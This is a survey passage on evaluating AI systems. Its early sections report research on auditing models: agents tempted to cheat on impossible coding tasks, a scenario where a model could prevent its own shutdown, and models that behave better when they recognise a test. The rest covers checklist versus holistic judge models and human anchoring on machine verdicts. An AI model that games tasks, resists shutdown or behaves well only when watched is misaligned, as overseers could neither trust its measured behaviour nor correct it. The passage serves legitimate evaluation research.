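An auditor model can also write a poor test. In the whistleblowing study, it sometimes asked the target leading questions, such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" Anthropic points out that such questions test whether the target follows a hint, not whether it would act on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the auditor, confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts.

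The auditor's style can also reveal that a conversation is a test. In one comparison, its simulated users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as users in real chats and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. In one scenario, the messages were dated 2024, which a more recently trained model could recognise as out of date.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by showing a judge model an audit transcript beside a real one and asking which was the test. A judge that could not tell them apart would be wrong about half the time. In 50 audits that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible task, the judge mistook the audit for the real transcript in 4.6% of comparisons. When the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool descriptions and program code, the figure rose to 32.8%.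 The real transcripts were 25 sessions from one researcher's own work, so the figures might differ for other users.

Better materials help less when the situation is unusual. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the rate was near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the seed instruction raised it to 15.0%, and also adding the materials raised it only to 19.3%.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on called Dish that runs the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, with that program's own system prompt and tools. The auditor still makes up the results of most tool calls, so an error in those results can reveal to the target that it is being tested.

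Making a test more realistic can keep it from measuring what it was designed to measure. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic moved the planted opportunities for misbehavior to later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material. Several models then scored lower on taking drastic action without being asked. When researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity. The low scores were correct for what those models did, but they did not measure what the models would have done if they had noticed the opportunity.

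Meridian Labs tells reviewers to check a few dimensions that grade the audit itself before interpreting the others. These cover whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, whether the conversation repeated itself, how realistic it was, and whether the target recognised the test. Petri can also have a model check the auditor's messages for realism before the target sees them, but this check is off by default.

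### When a model recognises a test

Audit results will look too good if a model behaves better when it detects a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's output often included speculation about whether it was being tested, and Anthropic expected its scores in the more extreme scenarios, such as those about self-preservation, to slightly understate its misbehaviour.

The developers mainly respond by removing clues that the scenario is a test. Anthropic reports that the realism check and rewritten seed instructions in Petri 2.0 together reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. For a model that had said so in 20% of transcripts, a drop of that size would bring the rate to about 10.5%.

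Most target models misbehaved about as often as before. Recognising the test may have had little effect on their behaviour, or the remaining clues may have been enough for them to recognise it without mentioning it in their output. Anthropic expects greater realism to reduce unstated recognition too, but says it has no concrete evidence yet of how much.

Kissane and colleagues' comparison does not depend on what the target says. In their cheating scenarios, greater realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often, but with wide uncertainty. They also warn that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is not being tested, and audits that lose most of the comparisons are unlikely to make it that certain.

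Their method measures whether a judge can spot a test when it is asked to look for one and given a real transcript for comparison. The target model gets neither the request nor the transcript, and may not be looking for a test. Models can also mistake real use for a test. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, in about 1% of cases the models said they were being tested.

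Auditors can also remove suspicious transcripts from the count. Gupta and colleagues tried this on 150 transcripts that tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself when choosing between options. The model showed less of this bias in transcripts that scored high for being unrealistic, for testing the behaviour poorly, or for the model recognising the test, so leaving them out raised the measured rate slightly. This is consistent with models behaving better when they recognise a test, but implausible scenarios may also be worse at bringing out the bias. A team that removes such transcripts should report the rate both with and without them.

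## Whether splitting a judgement into parts makes it more accurate

Petri's judge model scores each transcript on 38 dimensions, and HealthBench's typically judges about 11 criteria per conversation. A reviewer can check these narrow verdicts more easily than a single broad one. Many researchers also claim that decomposed judgements, which combine separate answers to smaller questions, are more accurate than holistic ones. *Prosa* (2026), an evaluation of replies to real users in Brazilian Portuguese, gives the usual argument that a single criterion is simpler to judge. A judge model that gives one overall number has to weigh many qualities at once, which takes a strong model and hides the reasoning.

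This claim conflates four outcomes. Splitting a judgement might make judge models agree more with each other, agree more with people, or match known labels more often, or it might help a reviewer find and fix mistakes. Any one of these can improve without the others. Suppose the kettle shop's rubric does not mention postage. Several judge models could apply it identically and agree with staff who grade from the same rubric, yet every reply that leaves out the postage would score too high. A reviewer might notice that postage is missing from the criteria, or might trust the list because it looks thorough.

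### Agreement between judge models

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) aims to reduce the differences between the scores that different judge models give the same text. It attributes these differences to subjective criteria and rating scales, and replaces the scale with a checklist of yes/no questions. The score is the share of questions that the judge model answers with yes.

In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) extended this method at the software company Salesforce. They turn a prompt, such as one about a summary's coherence, into yes/no questions. A judge model answers them, and a small trained program converts the answers into a score from 1 to 5. They expect the checklist to limit the effect of errors, because a judge model that misreads one question will probably not misread every related one.

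The test used four judge models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a public set of summaries. Agreement between the judge models rose from 0.84 to 0.96. Agreement here is 1 minus the average difference between two judge models' scores, with the difference rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the five-point scale, the average difference fell from 0.64 to 0.16 points. But the measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so four judge models that gave every summary a 4 would reach a perfect 1. The trained program may have raised agreement partly in this way, because it learned to predict average human ratings, and such programs tend to stay near the overall average when the answers are of little help in predicting the rating.

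Nguyen and Ghose therefore advise reading agreement together with accuracy. They measured accuracy as the distance from the human ratings. On coherence, using the plain share of yes answers as the score was less accurate than an ordinary prompt that asks for a score. With the trained program, the checklist was the most accurate method on all four qualities they tested. However, the program had learned from human ratings of half the summaries, while the ordinary prompt used no human ratings, so the result doesn't show that the checklist alone caused the improvement.

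*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports a larger rise in agreement. This benchmark gives agents unsolved biomedical research questions, so it has no answer key. Instead, a language model writes five to eight criteria for each question, which are frozen before grading starts. One question is whether therapies aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer must mention a particular protein, acknowledge that no such therapy has entered a trial for Alzheimer's, and avoid claiming that one is proven.

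An answer's score is the share of available points it earns, as in HealthBench. Each criterion is worth 1 to 3 points, and an answer that partly meets a criterion gets half of its points.

The Spearman correlation between judge models' scores was 0.35 when they scored answers on a few abstract dimensions and 0.82 when they used frozen checklists. Jeong credits the freezing, because every judge model then applies the same criteria. But the criteria also became specific to each question, and the comparison does not separate the two changes. Jeong also left testing agreement with human experts for later work. The judge models could agree with each other and still be wrong. For example, if a trial of a therapy began after the checklist was frozen, they might all mark down an answer that reported it.

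### Agreement with human ratings

*Ask, Don’t Judge* introduces BINEVAL, another method based on yes/no questions. A language model generates the questions from the task's instructions, and a judge model answers each one independently for every output. BINEVAL then combines the answers into a score for each quality. Without any training, it reportedly matches or beats two earlier automatic scorers, UniEval and G-Eval, on three standard datasets. The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the result comes from splitting the judgement.

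A more direct test is to have the same model judge responses with and without a checklist. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* with eight models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, all since superseded. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six different ways. The judge models picked the better response in 885 pairs and rated 250 single responses from 1 to 5, judging each case ten times.

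The researchers also tried using a checklist only where a judge model's ten verdicts without one were inconsistent. On pairs, this selective use significantly improved results in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge model and checklist type, and using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight models. On single ratings, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations.

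The human ratings may partly explain that second result. The reported correlation between experts rating single responses was only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones, which makes it hard for a better judge model to show an improvement. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many checklist items with little relation to the human scores overlapped with criteria people had written themselves, so the raters may not have applied those criteria consistently.

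Once a team has split a judgement, it must decide how finely to grade each part. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, examined this with 2,593 human-written criteria for 101 research tasks. Nine annotators and three judge models marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied in reports from three research agents. Agreement between judge models and people, measured by macro-F1, was 0.53 to 0.57 with all three grades, and 0.72 to 0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad.

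Most of that rise may be arithmetic. If the three verdicts were equally common, a judge model that guessed at random would have a macro-F1 of 0.33, and the same merging would raise it to 0.50. That is a gain of 17 points, compared with 16 to 22 for the real judge models. The researchers also merged existing verdicts instead of collecting new ones with two options, so the result does not show that people or judge models decide better with only two. Merging left the ranking of the three agents unchanged.

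The wording of criteria had a clearer effect. Adding brief examples to each criterion raised two-way agreement by 1 to 3 points. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 19 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria. Adding detail to a checklist can therefore move it further from what people wanted.

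### Claims in the answer and claims in the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared the two kinds of judgement under tighter control. A judge model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. It had to label the candidate as supported by the reference, partially supported or unsupported, and a correct candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang kept the judge model, the texts and the level of detail in the instructions the same, and compared four procedures:

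- The judge model applies a holistic rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- It lists the claims in the candidate and checks each one against the reference.
- It lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
- It makes both lists.

The first dataset was ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and need answers with several parts. For each of 200 questions, one candidate was an exact copy of the reference, and the other contained half of the expected answers. These are the shares of correct labels, in per cent:

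| Judge model | Candidate's claims | Holistic rubric | Reference's claims | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | not run | not run |

The judge models scored 7 to 16 points higher with the holistic rubric than with the list of the candidate's claims, and highest with the list of the reference's claims. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, when given the list of the candidate's claims, did only slightly better than the 50% a judge would score by calling every candidate supported. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers with that list and 87% with the list of the reference's claims, while Gemini Flash Lite recognised 12.5% and 74.5%.

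Suppose the kettle shop's reference answer is "You can return a faulty kettle within 90 days, and we pay the postage", and the assistant replies, "You can return it within 90 days." A list of the reply's claims contains the return and the time limit. The reference supports both, so the judge model may call the reply supported even though it omits the postage. A list made from the reference includes postage, so the judge model has to record that the reply does not cover it. However, if the reply also promised a free toaster, that promise would appear only in the list of the reply's claims.

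On ASQA, listing both the candidate's and the reference's claims was less accurate than listing the reference's claims alone. It also used over 70% more tokens than the holistic rubric, while the reference list used 28% to 29% more. On QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with many answers, the holistic rubric beat the list of the candidate's claims by 2 to 7 points, and the reference list was about as accurate as the rubric.

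The first result reversed on TruthfulQA, where the wrong candidates repeat common misconceptions and so contradict the reference. Checking the candidate's claims was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than using the holistic rubric, and the difference was significant for two of the four judge models. Zhang hypothesizes that working through the claims one at a time makes contradictions easier to notice.

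The holistic rubric told the judge model to consider completeness, but the main prompt for the candidate's claims did not. Zhang therefore tested a version of the claims prompt that asked for completeness, using 50 ASQA candidates. Claude Opus 4.6 still labelled only 39 correctly, compared with 44 to 47 under three versions of the holistic rubric. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking for completeness does not make up for using a list of the candidate's claims, which lacks whatever the candidate left out.

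All these labels come from how Zhang constructed the candidates. An ASQA answer labelled partially supported may be true in every detail, so checking it against the reference list is almost the same as applying the label's definition. Zhang also labelled 60 candidates from the three datasets by hand and disagreed with the constructed label on nine, all of them ASQA answers that Zhang accepted as correct but that were incomplete. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage.

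Those nine labels were enough to reverse the order. With GPT-4.1 as the judge model, these are the numbers of correct labels out of 60:

| Labels | Candidate's claims | Holistic rubric | Reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| Zhang's own | 54 | 53 | 51 |

The other judge models showed the same reversal. The first two methods differ by only one or two answers, and one person assigned all the labels, possibly after seeing the judge models' verdicts. This is too little evidence to show which method people would generally agree with, but it does show that which method is more accurate depends on whether an omission counts as an error. In the kettle shop example, leaving out the postage is an error. If the reference answer also mentioned the year the shop opened, leaving that out would not be an error, but a judge model that checks every claim in the reference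 would penalise both omissions.

References also rarely cover everything a good answer might contain. When Zhang had two Claude models write answers to 50 ASQA questions, judge models given the reference list accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers. Some of the full answers were probably incomplete, so the true error rate is unknown. Judges using the holistic rubric again matched the constructed labels more often than judges using the list of the candidate's claims, although a quarter of the answers meant to be shortened had only gained a full stop.

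### What a rubric asks and how it asks

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, separated the content of a rubric from its format. They built 12 imitation cloud computing systems with planted security problems, along with 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. One rubric had six checks for each system, written by hand. The other had 12, written by a language model. The researchers presented each rubric as a yes/no checklist, as one paragraph for a holistic verdict, or as a set of five-point scales. An output had to pass every check on the checklist. The table shows the percentage of correct reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed:

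| Rubric | Checklist | One paragraph | Five-point scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six handwritten checks | 95.8 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| 12 generated checks | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

With either rubric, the judge caught every flawed report in all three formats. With the generated rubric, it also failed nearly every correct report, mostly because that rubric included requirements that were not part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Changing the judge model to Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 changed the checklist results by only a few points. The handwritten rubric had an advantage because its author knew which problems the researchers had planted, but the experiment still clearly separates content from format.

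Without a rubric, Sonnet 5.5 passed every correct report, but also every report that had missed one of the planted problems. So when the judge model has no description of what an answer should include, a holistic judgement can miss omissions, just as a list of the answer's claims does.

Format mattered more on one dataset with human labels. Asgari and colleagues gave Sonnet 5.5 general checklists of three, six or ten questions and compared them with a free verdict. SummEdits contains summaries that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources, and RAGTruth contains answers and summaries in which people marked unsupported statements. The figures are percentages:

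| | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free verdict | 91.1 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| 3 checks | 86.3 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| 6 checks | 79.5 | 80.8 | 55.6 | 96.2 |
| 10 checks | 76.7 | 83.6 | 41.2 | 95.0 |

Longer checklists made the judge model stricter but not more accurate. On RAGTruth, balanced accuracy was about 84% for the free verdict, 85% with three checks and 68% with ten. On SummEdits, it fell from 84% to 80%.

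When Sonnet 5.5 read the same ten RAGTruth checks as one paragraph, it passed 75.0% of the good responses instead of 41.2%. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule that a response must pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good responses, and these mistakes are independent, 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good responses will pass. One check prohibited conclusions that the source didn't directly support, and it failed about half of the good answers to questions. Answering from several passages often requires a small inference, which the human annotators had accepted. A judge model reading the paragraph could let such an inference pass.

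The rule for combining the answers is therefore part of the judgement. On a larger set of security reports, a generated checklist passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4%, while three rounds of rewording by a language model left it at 5.6%. But a more tolerant rule will also pass a flawed report that fails only one check.

Overall accuracy can hide this, as it did for the judge model that never flagged a reply. The same checklist caught 98.6% of flawed reports, so its accuracy would be 89% on a validation set where 90% of the reports are flawed, but only 52% on one where half are.

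Sometimes changing the question does more than adding further ones. Arunkumar asked three judge models about explanations like the one given to the family whose application for public housing failed on two grounds. Each judge model rated whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing the facts named would reverse the decision, and how good the explanation was overall. A program computed which explanations could lead to a reversal, so the known labels did not depend on human opinion. The table gives each rating's AUROC for separating these explanations from the rest:

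| Judge model | Are the reasons correct? | Would acting on them work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judge models gave high marks for correctness to 84% to 89% of the explanations, since most of the reasons were true. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B succeeded when asked what would result from acting on the explanation. The overall rating did about as well for those two models and better for Qwen3.8-27B, so a narrow question is not always easier to answer. But the models gave the overall rating after answering the question about acting on the explanation. When GPT-6 Luna gave the overall rating in a separate call, its AUROC on a smaller sample fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Answering the narrower question first had apparently led the model to notice something that it then used in its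 overall rating.

### What separate answers offer a reviewer

Some researchers accept slightly worse verdicts so that people can inspect them. *SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) collects the mistakes a judge model makes when comparing pairs of responses and turns them into narrower questions. For each new pair, the judge model answers the relevant questions with A, B or "not applicable", and the majority decides.

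On 1,000 held-out pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, splitting the judgement into parts was less accurate than making a holistic judgement for all three judge models. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 88.0% to 82.0% for Gemini Flash Lite, and from 69.8% to 66.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B. The last two differences were statistically significant. These figures exclude tied votes, which made up 21.3% of pairs for Qwen2-VL-7B.

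The averages combine large gains and large losses. On prompts that a model should refuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.5%, because some of the questions dealt specifically with refusals. On harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, accuracy fell by 27% in relative terms when the system applied irrelevant safety questions. A reviewer can see from the separate votes which questions caused such an error. A tied vote can also be a sign that a pair is hard. On the 3.5% of pairs where Gemini 2.5 Flash's votes were tied, its holistic judgement was right only 69.5% of the time. However, the method takes a lot of computation. With ten questions in each of 25 groups, it needs about 282 calls to the judge model per pair, though two questions per group were enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

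Separate answers can also help a team repair its rubric. Asgari and colleagues share the responsibility for each failed output equally among the checks that failed it. If F is the number of those checks, each gets:

share = 1 / F

Suppose the kettle shop's rubric checks the time limit, the postage and, needlessly, whether the reply recommends descaling. A bad reply fails the first two checks, so each gets half a point of credit. A good reply fails only the descaling check, which gets a full point of blame. Over many replies, the shop can see which checks catch bad replies that the others miss, and which mainly reject good ones. It needs only one human pass-or-fail label per reply.

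These are reasons to expect reviewers to benefit, but Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef did not test their record of votes with reviewers. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* argues from experience that yes/no questions are also quicker for people, because they don't have to debate whether an output deserves a 3 or a 4. It recommends tracking gradual progress with several yes/no checks, such as one for each of five facts a reply should contain.

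### A comparison that could settle the question

A fair test would begin with ordinary outputs from a language model. Before seeing any automated verdict, several experts would label each output, recording whether it is acceptable overall and which criteria it meets. The same judge model would then apply the same criteria in two formats, once as a paragraph with a single overall verdict and once as separate questions. If the team used human labels to train a program that combines the separate answers, the team would also have to use the same number of labels to adjust the scores from the single-verdict format.

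The team would report omissions, contradictions and invented details separately, because Zhang's results depended on the type of error. It would also need more labels than many of these studies had. If the two formats gave different verdicts on 15% of outputs and their overall accuracy differed by five percentage points, the team would need about 470 labelled outputs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

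A second experiment would measure how useful separate answers are to reviewers. The team would randomly assign reviewers to see one overall verdict, the same verdict with a list of the criteria, or a separate answer for each criterion. Results from the second group would show whether the list alone helps. Each group would receive some verdicts that the team knew to be wrong, and the team would record how many of these the reviewers corrected, how many correct verdicts they made wrong, and how long they took. If separate answers helped reviewers correct enough additional mistakes, the final scores could be more accurate even when the judge model's own verdicts were slightly worse, as they were in *SESSE*.

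## Whether seeing a machine's verdict helps or sways the reviewer

A reviewer can correct a wrong verdict only if she notices that it is wrong, and seeing it before she forms her own may make that harder. Most review tools show her a label, a score or a reason and leave the decision to her. Their designers expect this to help her find mistakes. Sceptics expect her to accept what the tool shows, so that it replaces the judgement it was supposed to inform. Psychologists describe two tendencies that would have this effect: anchoring, which is staying too close to the first answer one sees, and automation bias, which is accepting an automated system's output too readily.

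Seeing a machine's verdicts can both help and sway the same reviewer. Suppose one of the kettle shop's staff labels 85% of replies correctly when she works alone, and the judge model labels 86% correctly. When she sees its verdicts, she keeps 98% of the correct ones but catches only 40% of the wrong ones. Her labels are then correct for 0.86 × 0.98 + 0.14 × 0.40, or 90% of replies, which is better than either did alone. But if her own mistakes were unrelated to the judge model's, her accuracy on the replies it got wrong has fallen from 85% to 40%. Showing her the verdicts therefore helps if the shop only wants correct labels for these replies, but hurts if it wants to find out how often the judge model fails.

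### An experiment with suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how far suggestions move people's labels. They recruited 410 paid participants through the website Prolific and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read excerpts from recorded group conversations and chose the themes that applied from a prepared list. The list had 20 themes for the New York conversations, which dealt with COVID-19 vaccines and community resources, and 41 for the Boston conversations, which dealt with problems such as housing and street violence.

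For the New York excerpts, one group worked without help. Three others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, as a list headed "Suggested tags", as a list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted in the answer form. To see whether the results depended on the model or the material, the researchers repeated the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and then with GPT-4 on the Boston excerpts, with another unassisted group for comparison. In each of the seven groups, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, for a total of about 7,000 annotations.

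| Conversations | Suggestions | Average seconds per excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, plain list | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, list marked as AI | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4, highlighted in advance | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama, plain list | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, plain list | 84.4 |

The researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time, but the assisted groups took longer. Those groups also had to rate the suggestions on each excerpt, which may explain some or all of the extra seconds.

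People who saw suggestions on the New York excerpts felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the task better, though their understanding did not measurably change. Each participant also received two test excerpts whose label nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on. People with and without suggestions failed these about equally often, 11.6% of the time overall. This test could identify people who had stopped reading, but its excerpts were too easy to show whether people relied on the suggestions to decide doubtful cases.

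The labels themselves changed a great deal. The next table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that people also chose for the New York excerpts. Each range spans the results for the three ways of showing the suggestions.

| People who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
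| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Llama's suggestions had a smaller effect, with an overlap of 65% when three of five people had to agree. Labeling the list as AI output did little to reduce its influence, since the overlap was also above 80% among people who saw the label.

Someone using the labels to study the conversations would also have reached a different conclusion. Without suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal reason for getting vaccinated, with 4 excerpts out of 200. With GPT-4's plain list, it had 19 and tied for second most common.

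### Grading a model with labels that it influenced

Schroeder and colleagues then calculated each model's F1 score on each theme, taking the majority choice of the five people as correct. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the unassisted labels. With the same suggestions, each model averaged 0.79 against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions. On a theme about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

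This is circular, because the model helped to write the answer key. The kettle shop could make the same mistake when it validates its judge model. Working blind, the staff disagreed with the judge model on 14 of 100 replies, 6 that it flagged and 8 that it did not. If they had seen its verdicts first and given way on half of each group, the validation set would have looked like this:

| | Staff label blind | Staff see the verdicts first |
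|---|---|---|
| Flagged, staff say bad | 12 | 15 |
| Flagged, staff say good | 6 | 3 |
| Not flagged, staff say bad | 8 | 4 |
| Not flagged, staff say good | 74 | 78 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Kappa | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Kappa has risen from "moderate" to "substantial" on the usual scale, although the judge model has not improved. The mistake also affects later estimates. When the judge model flagged 300 of 1,000 new replies, the shop used the model's error rates to estimate that 43% were bad. With the rates from the right-hand column, the same formula gives 35%.

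More reviewers would not solve this if they all saw the same verdicts. When GPT-4's themes were already highlighted, all five people agreed on 38% of them, compared with 8% when nobody saw suggestions. A researcher who measures reliability by agreement would conclude that the highlighted labels were better. A second judge model may not be an independent check either if it can see the first one's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) argues that earlier scores compromise a judge model's independence.

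This doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. The unassisted participants agreed poorly on many themes, and with a list of 20 they may have overlooked some that GPT-4 found. GPT-4 and Llama also matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the unassisted group, which could mean that they shared a sensible reading of the themes or a bias. Community workers in New York wrote the list of themes and labelled quotes with it themselves, so their labels would be a fairer standard for judging which group of participants labelled more accurately.

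The size of the effect may also be specific to this study. It used a 2023 preview version of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced both. Reviewers would be right to agree more often with better suggestions. The participants were crowdworkers with no known tie to the communities, and the task was deliberately ambiguous. The researchers suggest testing whether experts anchor less on a model's suggestions. A reviewer who knows the shop's returns policy would probably find it easier to keep to her own judgment about a time limit than about courtesy.

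### Errors that people catch and miss

When a task has known answers, researchers can check whether people accept wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, also a preregistered experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures in tables from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the sentence was correct. (Scopes are categories of emissions, such as those from a company's own operations.) The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without an AI, so that they could control where the errors appeared and what kind they were.

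| Planted error | Share of cases where people rejected it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure, such as one with a digit changed | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the task's definitions | 31% |

Participants usually caught errors they could find by comparing the sentence with the table. They missed most of the errors that required applying a rule, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Automation bias may not explain these misses. In one table the suggestion was right, but people needed to know a technical distinction to see why, and only 21% handled it correctly. Someone deferring to the AI would have accepted it. The rules were evidently hard, and because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show how many of the same mistakes people would have made without them.

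Scores came from the last seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with right ones. Average accuracy was 66% to 68%. A person who rejected all seven suggestions without reading them would have scored 57%.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions than the other participants but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors. A review form that asks for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees may likewise encourage agreement, because agreeing takes less work. A tool could ask for a line of evidence with every decision, but the experiment did not test this.

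Beck and colleagues found no clear effect from a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. People who saw three wrong suggestions in a row at the start were no more wary afterwards. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about AI and automation in a survey a week earlier, those with less favourable views caught more errors. Sceptical people may differ in other ways too, so this does not show that making reviewers more sceptical would make them more accurate.

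### Tools that show what a verdict rests on

If people miss errors because checking takes effort, a tool might help by making a verdict easier to check. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built on this idea. A judge model picks out the fragments of an output that bear on a criterion, describes the role each one plays, and rates it as positive or negative. In one example, a language model explains the immune system to a young child and describes cells "shooting their special microscopic guns". The judge model labels this fragment as personification when assessing engagement and as war imagery when assessing age appropriateness. The score is the share of fragments rated positive. A map groups fragments with similar roles from different outputs, so a reviewer can see whether the judge model treats them alike.

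Ten people with experience of language-model projects tried two versions of the tool. One showed the fragments, and the other showed an overall score and explanation for each output, with the relevant passages highlighted. They had 15 minutes with each version to list problems in 100 short horror stories or advertisements and in the judge model's evaluations of them. They found an average of 3.40 problems in the evaluations when using fragments and 2.30 when using overall scores. These problems included verdicts they disagreed with and inconsistent ratings.

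They also found fewer problems in the stories and advertisements themselves, 2.70 versus 3.60, although the difference could be due to chance. The totals are almost the same, 6.10 and 5.90. The fragments seem to have shifted people's attention from the outputs to the judge model, which is useful for validating a judge but not necessarily for repairing the model under test. Several participants said that they lost sight of the whole text.

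Finding a fault in a judge model also did not guarantee that people could correct it. Participants tried to fix two given faults by revising the criterion or adding examples. For the advertisements, the corrections worked on 77% of test cases with fragments and 73% with overall scores. For the horror stories, the figures were 25% and 38%. Only five people worked under each combination. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result on the stories to long fragments, which people had to add whole even when they objected to a single phrase.

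A tool can also try to explain a judge model's general policy. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) does this in two stages for judge models that detect harmful requests. The first program, CLoVE, explains single verdicts. A language model proposes reasons for each possible verdict, a statistical method finds the words that most influenced the actual verdict, and another model discards reasons that those words do not support. When one judge model wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful, CLoVE attributed the verdict to "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context". The second program, GloVE, merges many such explanations into a short set of rules.

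The researchers tested the rules by using them to predict the judge models' verdicts on seven datasets. The predictions matched Granite Guardian's verdicts 71% to 98% of the time and LlamaGuard's 57% to 97% of the time.

The rules helped people much less. Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues saw ten requests each and predicted whether the judge model would label them harmful. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with rules from an older method 58%, when guessing would give 50%. Gajcin and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to understand the rules even though the rules were faithful. But the requests came from the dataset XSTest, on which the rules matched Granite Guardian's verdicts only 74% of the time and LlamaGuard's only 60%. Some of the participants' errors may therefore have come from inaccurate rules rather than from trouble understanding them.

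In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) tested whether it helps to let people search through automated scores. Their tool shows a model's explanations for its answers to questions about pictures, and gives three scores for each explanation. Reviewers can filter by any combination of the scores, then open a case to see how the software calculated each one. In one case, the model wrongly called the relationship between a cow and some sheep symbiotic. The explanation scored a perfect 1 for covering the relevant concepts, and a reviewer who opens the case can see that this was because it mentioned a cow and sheep.

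Sixteen researchers and practitioners, most of them doctoral students, spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet that contained the same information. They flagged an average of 2.44 cases with possible problems in ExCritique and 1.69 in the spreadsheet. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so the true gain could be close to zero. Participants' trust in the scores did not change significantly.

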